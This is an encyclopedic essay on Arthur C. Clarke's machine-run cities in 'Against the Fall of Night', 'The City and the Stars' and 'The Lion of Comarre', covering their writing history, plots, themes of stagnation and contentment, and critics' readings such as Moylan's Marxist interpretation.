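# Arthur C. Clarke's machine-run cities: Diaspar and Comarre

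## The three stories and the first version of Diaspar

Diaspar and Comarre are fictional cities in three early works by the British science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke (1917–2008). Diaspar is the setting of "Against the Fall of Night", a short novel that first appeared in 1948, and of *The City and the Stars*, Clarke's 1956 rewrite of it. Comarre, a hidden city where people lie dreaming and machines supply the dreams, is the setting of a separate story, "The Lion of Comarre", from 1949. In all three works, machines run a comfortable society, and one young man is not content with it. The trouble in these places is that hardly anyone wants anything to be different; the machines never turn on the people they serve.

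### Writing and rewriting

Clarke traced the first story to an image that came to him in 1936, "plus or minus a year". He described the story's history in a May 1989 foreword to *Beyond the Fall of Night* (1990), which prints the old novel with a sequel by the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford. The image became the book's prologue, in which the people of Diaspar stand silent in their streets and watch a lone cloud dry up over the desert. Clarke wrote it down with no plan to go further. By late 1940 he had several drafts, and he finished a 15,000-word version in North Wales, where the government had evacuated his audit office. The war then took up most of five years. He completed a full draft in January 1946 and sent it to John W. Campbell, the editor of *Astounding*, who rejected it after three months. Clarke rewrote the ending that July, and Campbell took another three months to reject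 the new version. *Startling Stories* printed it in November 1948.

"The Lion of Comarre" followed in *Thrilling Wonder Stories* in August 1949, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Clarke, Arthur C*. Gnome Press, a small American publisher, accepted "Against the Fall of Night" that September but did not publish it as a book until 1953. The book is short, at under 45,000 words according to *31. Against the Fall of Night*, an entry in an online history of the press. The two early stories appeared together in one volume in 1968.

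Clarke had a special affection for his first novel but, as he wrote in the 1989 foreword, was "never completely satisfied with it". A long sea voyage to Australia, to dive on the Great Barrier Reef, gave him time to start over, and he finished *The City and the Stars* in Queensland. According to Centauri Dreams' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2013), an essay on a blog about deep-space exploration, his 1955 preface to the new book gave a second reason for the rewrite: developments in information theory (the mathematics of storing and sending messages) had led him to rethink the future course of humanity. The essay also cites an estimate by Clarke's biographer Neil McAleer that three quarters of the prose was new. Clarke assumed that the rewrite would replace the original, but some readers preferred the first book and publishers kept reissuing it. By 1989 he had given up trying to decide which was better.

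The best-attested influence on both is Olaf Stapledon, the English philosopher and novelist whose *Last and First Men* follows the human species through its future evolution. According to Centauri Dreams, Clarke read it at twelve and was also avidly reading second-hand American science fiction magazines. SF Encyclopedia places the 1953 book in the tradition of the British scientific romance and counts it among the works that bring that tradition close to its "natural climax". The book's title comes from a poem by A. E. Housman. Stapledon's influence is easiest to see in the time scale. When Alvin, the hero, looks for earlier people who tried to leave Diaspar, he finds that the last attempt was about fifteen million years before.

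### The plot both Diaspar books share

Diaspar stands in a desert that covers the Earth, whose oceans dried up long ago. The people of Diaspar believe that theirs is the last city, and that humanity once ruled the stars until a race called the Invaders drove it home. They cannot bear to think about anything beyond the walls. Alvin doesn't share this fear, and he finds the one surviving line of an underground transport system. It takes him to Lys, a green country behind mountains, whose people live in villages, read one another's minds, age and die. Lys has hidden its existence from Diaspar, and its leaders mean to keep it hidden, so they will let Alvin either stay for good or go home without his memory of the place.

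Alvin accepts neither. He escapes to Diaspar with the help of an ancient robot he has borrowed from the ruins of Shalmirane, the fortress where humanity supposedly held off the Invaders. The robot's first owner, a religious teacher called the Master, forbade it to reveal what it knows. Alvin gets round this order and learns that the Master's starship is buried in the sand outside the city, still in working order. With a friend from Lys (Theon in the first book, Hilvar in the second), he flies to the Seven Suns, a ring of stars too regular to be natural. They land on a dead world, where they are found by Vanamonde, a mind without a body that can see the whole past but understands it only as a child would. Vanamonde follows them back to Earth, and the scholars of Lys begin to piece together from its memories what really happened.

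Very little of the legend turns out to be true. In the version in *Against the Fall of Night* (1953), chapters 17 and 18, humans never conquered the stars. Other species reached them first. Humans toured the galaxy in borrowed ships, met minds far beyond their own, and went home to spend millions of years improving themselves before they joined an empire of many races as equals. The empire's largest project was to make a mind without a body. The races of the galaxy reasoned that a species' picture of the universe depends on its body and senses, so only a bodiless mind could hope to form a true one. They worked on the project for half a billion years. Their first success, the Mad Mind, was either insane or "implacably hostile to matter", and it ravaged the galaxy until its makers shut it inside an artificial star, the Black Sun. They could not destroy it, and it will be free when that star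 dies.

They looked for the flaw and, though many protested, tried again. The second attempt produced Vanamonde. Most of the empire then left the galaxy to meet another civilization, and the people of Diaspar and Lys descend from some of those who refused to go. The Invaders never existed. Engineers built Shalmirane to destroy the Moon when it began to fall. People in a later, superstitious age seem to have distorted the record to avoid a sense of failure.

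Clarke includes an artificial mind that turns on its makers, but it has no part in running a city. Diaspar's machines have done what their builders intended for longer than anyone can remember.

### How the first Diaspar lives

The city in the 1953 text is pleasant by most measures. Moving roadways carry people at up to a hundred miles an hour, machines called synthesizers make whatever anyone needs, and the inhabitants spend very long lives among beautiful things. Clarke grants in chapter 1 that they are perhaps "as contented as any race the world had known", but a few lines later he judges that their world has for ages been "sinking into a gracious decadence".

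Nearly all the art worth making in Diaspar already exists. Alvin tries music but gives it up, because it has grown so complex that he might need a thousand years to master it. He then tries a device that makes pictures from thoughts, but most of what he produces copies the old masters, whether he means it to or not. The city's outer towers face away from the desert, and Alvin knows of only one place with a view over it, a ventilation shaft high in a tower where nobody lives any more.

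Rorden, the Keeper of the Records, rejects the word "decadence", which he hears in a message that a distant predecessor, Alaine of Lyndar, left for any future citizen who might want to get out. Humanity has "simply altered", he tells Alvin in chapter 2, and "if we have lost anything, we're not aware of it". This is a weak defence, because people who had lost their curiosity would be the least likely to notice. Clarke also contradicts him in the same chapter's narration, which refers to a long decline of the human will. Every few generations, Clarke adds, a mind of the old kind still appears, frets for a few centuries, and then conforms.

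The book gives two explanations for the decline. Alvin, addressing the Council in chapter 11, blames fear of the Invaders. Seranis, the leader of the village in Lys where he stays, also mentions the fear but puts more weight on immortality. In chapter 9 she argues that a world that abolishes death must also abolish birth, and that the bargain brought "contentment to the individual but stagnation to the race". Alvin is the only child in Diaspar for seven thousand years, while Lys, which gave up immortality ages ago, has villages full of children. The ending removes the reason for the fear by revealing that the Invaders are a myth, but it does much less to resolve the problem of life spans. Seranis's son, Theon, can only suggest that his people may live too briefly and Alvin's certainly live too long, and that a compromise will come in time.

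The people of Lys have synthesizers, video screens and slow ground-cars, and machines deep underground bring up water from what remains of the oceans. They still grow some of their best food because they like to watch it grow. When Rorden visits in chapter 17, he wonders how the chief historian learned so much in a short life without machines to look things up. Clarke remarks that it does not occur to Rorden that people there have such wonderful memories because they lack these machines.

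Lys also unintentionally helps to keep Diaspar as it is. Seranis tells Alvin in chapter 5 that more people have come from the city than he would guess, that nearly all of them were outstanding, and that every one of them stayed. Diaspar has therefore been losing the people who might have changed it. In chapter 18, Clarke describes the same process for the whole Earth, which grows conservative because its most adventurous people keep leaving for the stars.

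### The Keeper and the Associators

Rorden's post is the nearest thing the city has to a technical profession. He interprets the machines, which has required little initiative in the thousands of years he has held the post. His main instrument, the Associator, takes a set of facts and searches all human knowledge until it finds what connects with them. A search can take twenty years. The registers hold at least a hundred trillion facts, and other circuits erase information once it is obsolete. Rorden cheerfully tells Alvin that nobody in the world could say how any of this works.

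The search for a way out in chapter 3 shows what the Associator can do and where it needs help. Alaine had blocked direct questions about the exits, so Rorden searches indirectly. He reasons that a great city must once have had links with others, and that if no trace of them remains, somebody hid them. He has the machines check every major engineering work since the records began, and they find a report on the central park, which is millions of years younger than the city. The moving roadways all converge on the park, so they must once have led somewhere else. In the park stands the tomb of its builder, Yarlan Zey, and Rorden notices that the eyes of the statue inside are directed at one floor slab. He stands on it, thinks Alaine's name, and sinks towards a buried station.

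When Alvin complains that the report tells him little, Rorden scolds him for "letting the Associators do too much thinking for you". The advice is good, but Rorden only partly follows it himself. On the way to the park, Alvin wonders aloud how the roadways move, and Rorden is astonished because the question has never occurred to him.

### The Master Robots and the copied robot

Rorden's skill is not enough to deal with the robot from Shalmirane. It will carry out any order, however complicated, but it freezes whenever Alvin asks about its origin. Rorden explains in chapter 10 that the difficulty is the lack of engineers, and he has to tell Alvin what an engineer was. People needed engineers only until the machines could look after themselves. Spaceships and flying machines disappeared when nobody had a use for them, and the knowledge of how to build anything was lost too.

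They take the robot down to the Master Robots, the machines that keep the city going. Hundreds of these white structures, with no moving parts, fill a cavern more than a mile across. Each has an enormous memory but rather little intelligence. They hold the patterns of everything the synthesizers make, and a person can turn a pattern into an object just by wishing for it. (In the 1956 book the city also stores the patterns of its people, and brings them back to life in new bodies.) Since the Master Robots have no direct knowledge of human beings, a smaller machine, the Interpreter, translates. It is nearly all intelligence, with hardly any memory, and it asks visitors on its screen to state their problem and to think clearly.

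Alvin hopes a repair will make the robot obey him fully. The screen replies that repair is impossible because the robot is of an unknown type. Then a second message announces that duplication is complete and asks him to sign for it. Two identical robots now hang in the air. The original still refuses to talk about its past, but the copy has the same knowledge and no prohibition against sharing it.

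The machines could not do what Alvin proposed, so they gave him what he was after by making a copy of the robot, which he had not asked for. Clarke does not explain how they could separate what the robot knew from the order to keep quiet about it, and he advises the reader not to think too hard about the powers involved. Diaspar depends on these machines for everything, but almost no one visits them. On the sheet that Alvin signs, the last signature before his is almost fifty thousand years old, and the two above it date from twenty-three million and fifty-seven million years ago.

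The Council, twenty old men who have not met before in Alvin's lifetime, then decides to close the line to Lys and has Rorden remove all mention of Lys from the records. Alvin is furious and thinks of the Master Robots as the city's real rulers, but in the book they maintain and supply Diaspar and show no sign of setting its policy.

The stubbornness that made the robot so hard to question had already helped Alvin escape from Lys in chapter 9. He ordered it to carry him home and ignore anything he said on the way. When Seranis and other telepaths seized his mind and made him beg the robot to put him down, it flew on. It followed his earlier order over his later ones, just as it had followed the Master's orders for millions of years. Only the copy is freed from the Master's orders. In chapter 12 the original stops obeying Alvin altogether. It has watched him defy the Master's commands one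 after another, and Clarke explains that it has gone insane. The Master's two other robots stay at Shalmirane beside the body of the old man who last controlled them, still waiting for his orders.

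## Comarre, the city of dream machines

Fear of the outside helps keep Diaspar's people at home. "The Lion of Comarre" takes place in a separate future, around the year 3100, where people fear little. They live all over the solar system and travel as they please. They still have their ancestors' science but have almost stopped adding to it.

### A world that thinks it has finished

In the opening chapters, translated into Russian in Clarke's *Лев Комарры и другие повести* (2022), the stream of inventions that shaped the world gradually stops towards 2600. By then machines do all the heavy work from inside the city walls or deep underground, and people take them as much for granted as the sunrise. There are still open questions in theory, and astronomers have enough work for another thousand years. But the best minds no longer go into practical science, and the famous names belong to artists,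 philosophers and statesmen. Clarke compares the engineers to doctors who once treated diseases that have since disappeared, because they did their job so well that nobody needs them. This situation lasts for five hundred years.

Richard Peyton III wants to be an engineer. His father is a celebrated sculptor who works in synthetic marble two miles up a tower, and his grandfather is a World Councillor. The family let him take technology as his main subject but never expected him to be serious about it. His father would mind less if Peyton idled, provided he did it with some artistry. Unlike Alvin, Peyton's father knows what an engineer is, and he finds his son's ambition embarrassing.

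Peyton and his father argue about whether there is anything left to invent. His father points out that robots were perfected five hundred years ago, that spaceships have not changed for about as long, and that the communications system is some eight centuries old. He challenges his son to name one important invention the world still lacks. Peyton replies that people said the same twelve centuries earlier, before electricity or flight. (Clarke's dates are slightly off, since that would be about 1900, when cities already had electric light.) Some branches of science may be complete, he concedes, but dozens of others have not even started. Humans landed on Pluto nine hundred years ago and have gone no farther.

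Peyton's father asks who wants to go to the stars. This objection is stronger than his first, because Peyton's history lesson shows only that people have wrongly declared invention finished before, not that anyone needs more of it now. Peyton answers that people once asked the same about the Moon, which is now forty-five minutes away and close enough to commute to. He then asks whether his father, a sculptor, has ever been fully satisfied with anything he made, and adds that only animals are content. His father admits that Peyton may have a point but continues to object.

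The criticism is fair, because this society still has some of its restlessness, now directed into the arts, where people still expect to improve on their previous work. Diaspar, where the arts have stagnated too, is in much deeper decline.

When his grandfather arrives to join the argument, Peyton jumps off the balcony. He falls for more than a mile before switching on a belt that slows his descent, then leaves in a three-hundred-year-old automatic aircraft. He has made so many illegal changes to it that nobody else could fly it safely. He is rebelling for the right to a trade, and the contents list for the August 1949 issue of *Thrilling Wonder Stories*, as reproduced by the pulp magazine reissue seller Radio Archives, describes him as "rebellious".

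### The sleepers and the lion

Peyton flies to Scientia, a city of scientists on an island far out at sea, to see his friend Alan Henson, a biologist. The chapter is named after the legend of Comarre. Rolf Thordarsen, a scientist of an earlier age, built the city for a group called the Decadents, and discontented people have gone looking for it ever since. According to reader summaries on the Goodreads page for *The Lion of Comarre*, nobody outside knows where the city is or what it contains, only that people who go there do not come back.

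The visitors have stayed in Comarre because they like it. Its robots can read minds, and its machines supply dreams that make people happier than waking life did. Peyton nearly stays too. *The Collected Stories of Arthur C Clarke* (2007), a fan's annotated guide to Clarke's short fiction, summarizes the plot as a man resisting addiction to a device that gives great pleasure. Peyton then tries to rescue the others but fails because they do not want to be rescued.

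Several Goodreads readers compare the city to *The Matrix*, the 1999 film in which machines keep humanity in a simulated world and live off its bodies. The two are similar, but the film's prisoners did not agree to be there, so anyone who frees them is clearly a liberator. The people in Comarre chose to go, which makes the case for freeing them less clear. Another reader's comparison, with the Lotus-Eaters of the *Odyssey*, is closer. Some of Odysseus's sailors eat the lotus and lose all wish to go home, but he drags them weeping to the ships and ties them under the benches, whereas Peyton leaves the sleepers in Comarre.

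The lion of the title is a real animal called Leo, who treats Peyton as his master. When a robot known as the Engineer threatens Peyton, Leo, who weighs half a ton, hits it at forty miles an hour. He knocks it flat, and its tentacles stop waving. Then he sits on it and licks his paws. He takes it for a shiny animal with the toughest hide he has met since he quarrelled with a rhinoceros many years before.

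Clarke plays the scene for comedy, but it also gets his hero out of trouble when argument might have failed. If the lion has a literary model, the likelier one is *Yvain*, the twelfth-century romance by Chrétien de Troyes, in which a knight saves a lion and it fights beside him from then on. One reader suspects that Clarke took the lion from a medieval French dream poem instead.

### Thordarsen's other machine

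Besides the dreams, Thordarsen left behind a robot with a will of its own. Peyton takes home the scientist's unfinished journal and promises to look further into how robots and humans depend on each other.

This directly answers the quarrel in the first chapter. Peyton's father put robots first on his list of things that nobody could improve, and he meant the silent kind that wait on people inside the walls. A robot that can want something is a different sort of machine, and its existence means that the most settled technology in the world was never finished. It also gives Peyton a problem to work on. He had ambition and talent, but his best example of an unsolved problem was a journey that hardly anyone wanted to make, whereas the journal contains one that somebody has already partly solved.

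Comarre, where people go to give up on the world, therefore also holds Thordarsen's discovery, which might get the world moving again. If the people who seek out the city are the discontented ones, it has been drawing them away from the rest of the world, much as Lys drew them away from Diaspar. Comarre has also kept the discovery from spreading, because visitors could take it home only if they wanted to leave.

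Clarke does not show whether the remedy works. The story is under seventy pages long, and even a Goodreads reviewer who enjoyed it found the ending abrupt. Another complained that vivid characters from the start never return. The new robot disproves the claim that everything has been invented, but the father's other question, who needs any more of it, is harder to answer with an invention. A contented public could ignore a robot with a will as easily as it ignores the stars. Presumably the hope is that the robot would be harder to ignore, because a servant that can refuse orders would disturb the comfort that keeps people content.

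### Has anyone wronged the sleepers?

The Decadents' choice is the simplest to defend. They wanted a refuge from the world, Thordarsen built them one, and they used it. It is hard to say why adults should not be allowed to spend their lives asleep if they may spend them on art that nobody needs, as Peyton's father does.

It is less clear that the people who came later consented. They knew only a legend about a place from which nobody returned, and choosing to look for Comarre is not the same as choosing to spend the rest of their lives in a dream. When a visitor agrees to enter, the machines can read his mind and detect what would tempt him most, an advantage that would make most people uneasy if a human salesman had it.

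The sleepers, however, say that they want to stay. Their dreams do resemble a drug, but discounting their word as an addict's because they are happy would rule out every satisfied sleeper's testimony in advance. They have also lived outside and prefer Comarre, whereas Rorden had no other life to compare with Diaspar's when he defended it.

Peyton's attempt to wake the sleepers can be defended. Someone absorbed in a dream is in no position to reconsider it, so a choice made once at the entrance could bind a person for life. Peyton could not ask the sleepers what they wanted without disturbing them. Once he had asked, he would have needed a much stronger reason to keep them awake. Their usefulness to a stagnant society is not enough, because even if it badly needs its malcontents, they have no duty to be unhappy for its sake.

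Twenty-five years after Clarke's story, the American philosopher Robert Nozick put a similar choice to readers of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined an "experience machine" that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, believing that it was all real. Nozick thought that we would refuse, for three reasons: we want to do certain things, not just feel as if we had done them; we want to be a certain kind of person, and someone floating in a tank is no kind of person in particular; and the machine would confine us to a man-made reality, with no contact with anything deeper. Felipe De Brigard replied in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010) that the refusal may be due in large part to people's preference for whatever life they already have. He asked students to imagine that they were already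 in such a machine and could leave. A little under half chose to stay when he said nothing about their real lives, and most chose to stay when he told them that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail.

As in De Brigard's version of the question, the sleepers Peyton finds are already inside, and leaving would mean losing the life they know. Their choice to stay is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the dream is better, just as an outsider's refusal to enter is weak evidence that it is worse. Nozick's machine would have given them a regular chance to change their minds, because its users come out briefly every two years to choose their next experiences. In Comarre, sleepers get that chance only if a visitor such as Peyton happens to arrive.

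## How critics have read the machine-run cities

The first reviewers of *Against the Fall of Night* judged it mainly as storytelling. In *The Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction* in August 1953, Anthony Boucher and J. Francis McComas called the book "brief but intense" and praised its "poetry and awe and wonder". Groff Conklin of *Galaxy* thought it light and simple, though "often richly imaginative". P. Schuyler Miller of *Astounding* thought Clarke told the story well enough to make it convincing.

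Alexei Panshin was less impressed in 1969, a year after the book's reissue. He found it largely undeveloped, writing that "too much is asserted, too little is examined". The complaint fits the ending especially well, since Clarke raises the question of how long people should live and then has Theon predict an eventual compromise. Thomas D. Clareson made a similar objection in *The Cosmic Loneliness of Arthur C. Clarke* (1976). He argued that Alvin largely controls the first half of the book but is then driven by what he discovers. The history of the galactic empire is introduced so suddenly, and on such a scale, that Alvin and Diaspar seem small beside it.

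SF Encyclopedia calls the 1956 rewrite "distinctly superior", but credits the original with an "almost cartoon-like clarity and freshness". Paul Weimer's 2018 Tor.com essay, *Two Improvised Fugues*, compares the books to two improvisations on the same musical material. Weimer finds the original more lyrical and the rewrite deeper. Much like Diaspar's people, he feels no need to examine the machinery, and he likes how little Clarke explains about it because this keeps the books from dating.

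### Moylan's Marxist reading

The most hostile scholarly reading is Moylan's *Ideological Contradiction in Clarke's The City and the Stars* (1977). Moylan argues that most writers and readers of science fiction are lower-middle-class people who resent their lack of power but want a better place in capitalist society more than they want to end it. Their typical hero is therefore a rebel who rises by his own efforts, and seldom a revolutionary. Such stories offer young readers what Moylan calls compensation, an imagined escape or success that teaches them little about what is wrong with their actual lives.

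Moylan sees Diaspar as a flawed technological utopia. It has abolished labor and want, and it clearly fascinates Clarke, but it has stopped growing. Moylan takes the growth Clarke finds lacking to be economic expansion, so that "a universe full of potential markets must be reconquered".

Moylan calls Lys, by contrast, "a classic communist utopia" and a "perfectly realized" one. Its villages largely govern themselves, each with its own products and intellectual work. People can develop several skills, and telepathy keeps them from being isolated. Moylan quotes Marx and Engels on a future in which a person might hunt in the morning and fish in the afternoon. He thinks that Clarke, writing during the Cold War, could imagine such a place but could not let it win. He reads the friendship between Alvin and Hilvar in the same way. In his view, because Hilvar is wiser, more loving and more useful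 to other people than Alvin, Clarke makes him homely and mortal and leaves Alvin to save the universe.

On this reading, Alvin's rebellion serves the society he rebels against. In the 1956 book, most citizens live again and again, with the city storing their minds between lives, but Alvin is a Unique, one of the few with no earlier lives. The city's designers arranged for Uniques to appear so that someone could eventually lead Diaspar back to the stars. Afterward, Alvin takes up engineering and works to make the desert Earth fertile again. Moylan places him "among the technocrats in control of society" and thinks Clarke is encouraging clever, alienated teenagers of the 1950s to become engineers and managers too.

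Moylan believes that at the end Alvin "restores Earth to its galactic hegemony" and that the threat of the Mad Mind gives the revived civilization the stimulus of a war economy. Moylan sees Alvin as the empire's young technocrat and Vanamonde, who must one day fight the Mad Mind, as its young soldier.

### The dispute over empire

The novel gives this last step little support. Alvin has what Moylan himself calls "the last operable starship". Someone planning an empire would have kept it, but Alvin sends it away with the robot to look for the peoples who left the galaxy, and he stays to work on Earth.

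Humanity also has no hegemony to regain, because it was only one of many races in the old empire. Moylan describes humanity as fleeing from the Mad Mind, but in the book the empire locks the Mad Mind away before leaving the galaxy. The Mad Mind's release is too far off for anyone to be preparing for war. The story has no markets either, because machines in Diaspar make whatever people want and nobody has anything to sell.

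Moylan also suggests that the Mad Mind expresses a fear of reason, and of socialism, once they escape the empire's control. But Vanamonde is also a pure intellect, and he is gentle and eager for company. Clarke would hardly have made him so likeable if he had been warning against uncontrolled reason.

The closing lines offer better evidence for Moylan's reading. Both Diaspar books end with the promise that humanity will someday go out to the stars again, so Alvin's decision to stay at home is not meant to be permanent for everyone. But humanity could return to the stars without ruling them. Clareson says that in Clarke's basic dream, man becomes "an active participant in the galactic community". He also quotes Clarke's 1968 introduction to the two early stories, which says that their heroes seek "wonder and magic, rather than any material gain". Clarke's statement does little to weaken Moylan's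 reading, since a writer can serve an ideology without meaning to, but Moylan would then need to show evidence of empire in the plot.

Paul March-Russell, the editor of the journal *Foundation*, reads the ending almost the opposite way in an interview with Sylvia Bishop, *The Best Books by Arthur C. Clarke* (2024). He connects the novel with decolonization. Diaspar has a faded imperial past, as Britain did in the mid-1950s, and its people must find a new, smaller place in the universe. He counts the smaller place as a gain because it makes them part of a much larger history.

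In the 1953 text, the scholar who recounts the galaxy's history leaves out the Earth because its story is "too small a thread" in the tapestry. Clareson cites the line as a sign that the book has lost its sense of proportion, while March-Russell uses the same image to illustrate Clarke's humility. March-Russell's comparison of Diaspar with Britain is not exact, because Britain had ruled an empire and Diaspar's people only believe that their ancestors did, so they have to give up a false memory as well as a grand idea of themselves.

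Gary Westfahl's book *Arthur C. Clarke* (2018) also counts against Moylan. According to Rob Browning's *Book Review* (2021), Westfahl points out that Clarke rejected the future history common in science fiction, in which humans leave the solar system, found a galactic empire and search for God. He writes that Clarke "consistently depicts futures wherein humanity is marginalized – or extinct". Westfahl is describing Clarke's whole career, so he cannot settle what happens in one novel, but the evidence in this novel supports his view.

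### Lys and the exceptional hero

Moylan's praise for Lys is also too generous. Its leaders will not let Alvin go home with his memory intact, and they use telepathy to seize control of his mind when he tries. Moylan lists telepathy among the things that free Lys's people from isolation, but does not consider how they use it against a visitor who disagrees with them. His labels for Lys are hard to reconcile. He calls it a feudal remnant early in the essay, and later both a medieval utopia and a communist one.

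The fears he finds in the novel include fears of control, collective life and a hidden enemy, so he could reply that Clarke gave Lys its sinister side because his readers were afraid of communism. But if he can explain Lys's virtues as a wish for communism and its vices as a fear of it, nothing Clarke wrote about Lys could count against the theory.

Other critics find fault with both societies. David N. Samuelson, in *Arthur C. Clarke* (1982), calls both Diaspar and Lys stagnant and thinks the ending promises a "new equilibrium" between them, as a fairy tale might. Weimer agrees that each place needs something from the other. One of his readers replied in the comments that both also need the universe outside, a useful correction because two closed societies that merged might only form a larger closed society. Lys's telepaths recover the true history from Vanamonde, and neither society could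 have faced its past without them, so Lys does not end up as the backwater Moylan describes.

Moylan's strongest point still holds. Change in Diaspar comes from one exceptional person, and the citizens never campaign or organize for it. The Council mostly reacts to what Alvin has already done. The first version of the city has discontented people, but they either conform or leave for Lys. The second version strengthens Moylan's case by making Alvin a Unique, so that even his revolt is part of the founders' plan. Weimer suggests that Alvin, given his "ultimate nature", may have inspired Neo in the sequels to *The Matrix*, another rebel whom the system has allowed for.

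"The Lion of Comarre", which Moylan does not discuss, follows the same pattern. Clareson notes that Peyton is the genetic reincarnation of Thordarsen, the genius who built Comarre. The first Alvin is the only child born in seven thousand years, and the second is a Unique. All three men who get out were unusual from birth, so the stories offer little hope for a city that has to rely on ordinary people.

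Moylan is less convincing when he treats Alvin's engineering career as a surrender. March-Russell sees work as a theme throughout Clarke's fiction and describes Diaspar's people as "hedonistic lotus eaters" with no work to do. According to Browning, Westfahl finds that Clarke's typical characters are solitary people who make up for their loneliness through their professions. Alvin is solitary, but no profession is open to him in Diaspar. If he fits Westfahl's pattern, engineering gives him the profession he lacked, though Moylan regards it as the end of his freedom.

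Moylan and March-Russell agree that Clarke distrusted politics. Moylan quotes *Profiles of the Future* (1962), in which Clarke hopes that politics and economics will matter much less in the future. March-Russell, a far friendlier critic, finds a similar attitude in *The Sands of Mars* (1951). The world government in that novel is benevolent, but real progress depends on scientists who keep their plans secret from it.

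### Machines that never fail

Stories about depending too much on machines were common well before Clarke's. H. Bruce Franklin's *Computers in Fiction* describes an early one, E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), in which people live in underground cells and a central machine meets nearly all their physical needs. When the machine breaks down, their civilization ends.

According to Clareson, the story that mattered most to Clarke was "Twilight" (1934) by John W. Campbell, who later rejected *Against the Fall of Night*. Campbell set it seven million years in the future, when machines that will run perfectly until the end of time have looked after people for too long. The last humans are childlike and waiting to die out. They have forgotten how the machines work and are no longer curious enough to find out. Clarke acknowledged that the story affected him emotionally, and Clareson reads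 both *Against the Fall of Night* and "The Lion of Comarre" as rejecting its pessimism. Clarke accepts nearly all of Campbell's premises, including the perfect machines and the lost knowledge, but not that curiosity must disappear from everyone.

This approach makes Alvin important mainly for what he does for the species. Clareson warned that anyone who reads the first book as a young man's search for himself will mistake it for psychological realism. A year later, Moylan put a "search for identity" at the center of his reading. They were discussing different versions of the story, and each critic's reading is more persuasive for the version he discusses. Alvin has little inner life in the 1953 version, but in the 1956 version he has to learn that he is a Unique and what the city's designers wanted from him.

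Clareson also points to a character in Clarke's *Prelude to Space* (1951) who calls the dream of the Lotus Eaters pleasant for the individual but "death for the race". Seranis makes almost the same argument about immortality. Since one character warns against idleness and the other against endless life, Clarke was evidently worried about contentment in general, and machines are one way to supply it.

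Critics differ more over the cure for stagnation in "The Lion of Comarre". Clareson stresses Peyton's meeting with the robot that has a will of its own. That meeting will lead to a "Third Renaissance", in which humans and machines share the future as equals. Samuelson leaves the robot out of his summary, in which Peyton rescues society by overcoming a "dream-factory" and separating its knowledge of the mind from the harm it does.

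Clareson argues that people stop depending on machines as servants and accept them as partners, while Samuelson argues that they keep what is useful in a dangerous invention. Clareson's reading better explains why Clarke included such a robot. Both critics are more confident than the plot justifies, because the story ends before anyone has tried either approach.

### Enclosed worlds and the Central Computer

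SF Encyclopedia calls *The City and the Stars* one of the genre's strongest tales of "conceptual breakthrough", stories in which a character's picture of the world gives way to a larger and truer one. Its entry *Pocket Universe* (2024) describes a related pattern. The characters mistake a small world for the whole of reality, and taboos keep them from learning otherwise. A young hero escapes, and in doing so grows up. The purest examples take place on starships whose crews have forgotten, over many generations, that they are aboard a ship.

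The entry does not mention Diaspar, which fits the pattern only in part. Its people know that the desert and the stars exist, but they are wrong about what is out there and why they stay in, so Alvin has to overcome a false history as well as a wall. The entry also remarks that most science fiction loses momentum if the story continues in the new world that the hero has reached. That may explain Clareson's disappointment with the second half of *Against the Fall of Night*, because Clarke continues the story long after the escape. Clarke also imagined an enclosure with no way out in "The Wall of Darkness", published in July 1949, a month before "The Lion of Comarre". In that story, the wall that blocks the hero's way has no other side.

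Critics disagree about whether the machines imprison Diaspar's people. Transparency Now's *Three false utopias that entrap humanity in gilded prisons of technology* compares the novel to Forster's "The Machine Stops" and treats the Central Computer, the intelligence made up of all the city's machines, as the equivalent of Forster's machine. March-Russell calls the same computer benevolent and links it to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, which was becoming widely known in the 1950s. A recent review on the Amazing Stories website describes it as an AI from before anyone had coined the term, although John McCarthy and his colleagues used "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 research proposal, a year before the novel came out. The reviewer asks whether technology is our savior, our prison or both, but does not answer.

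Most citizens stay in Diaspar because they fear everything beyond it, as the city's human designers intended. The Central Computer helps maintain that fear by preserving it with the rest of a citizen's mind and restoring it with each new body. But the computer does not behave like the guard that the word "prison" suggests, since it helps Alvin get round the Master's order of silence, and the robot then leads him to the starship.
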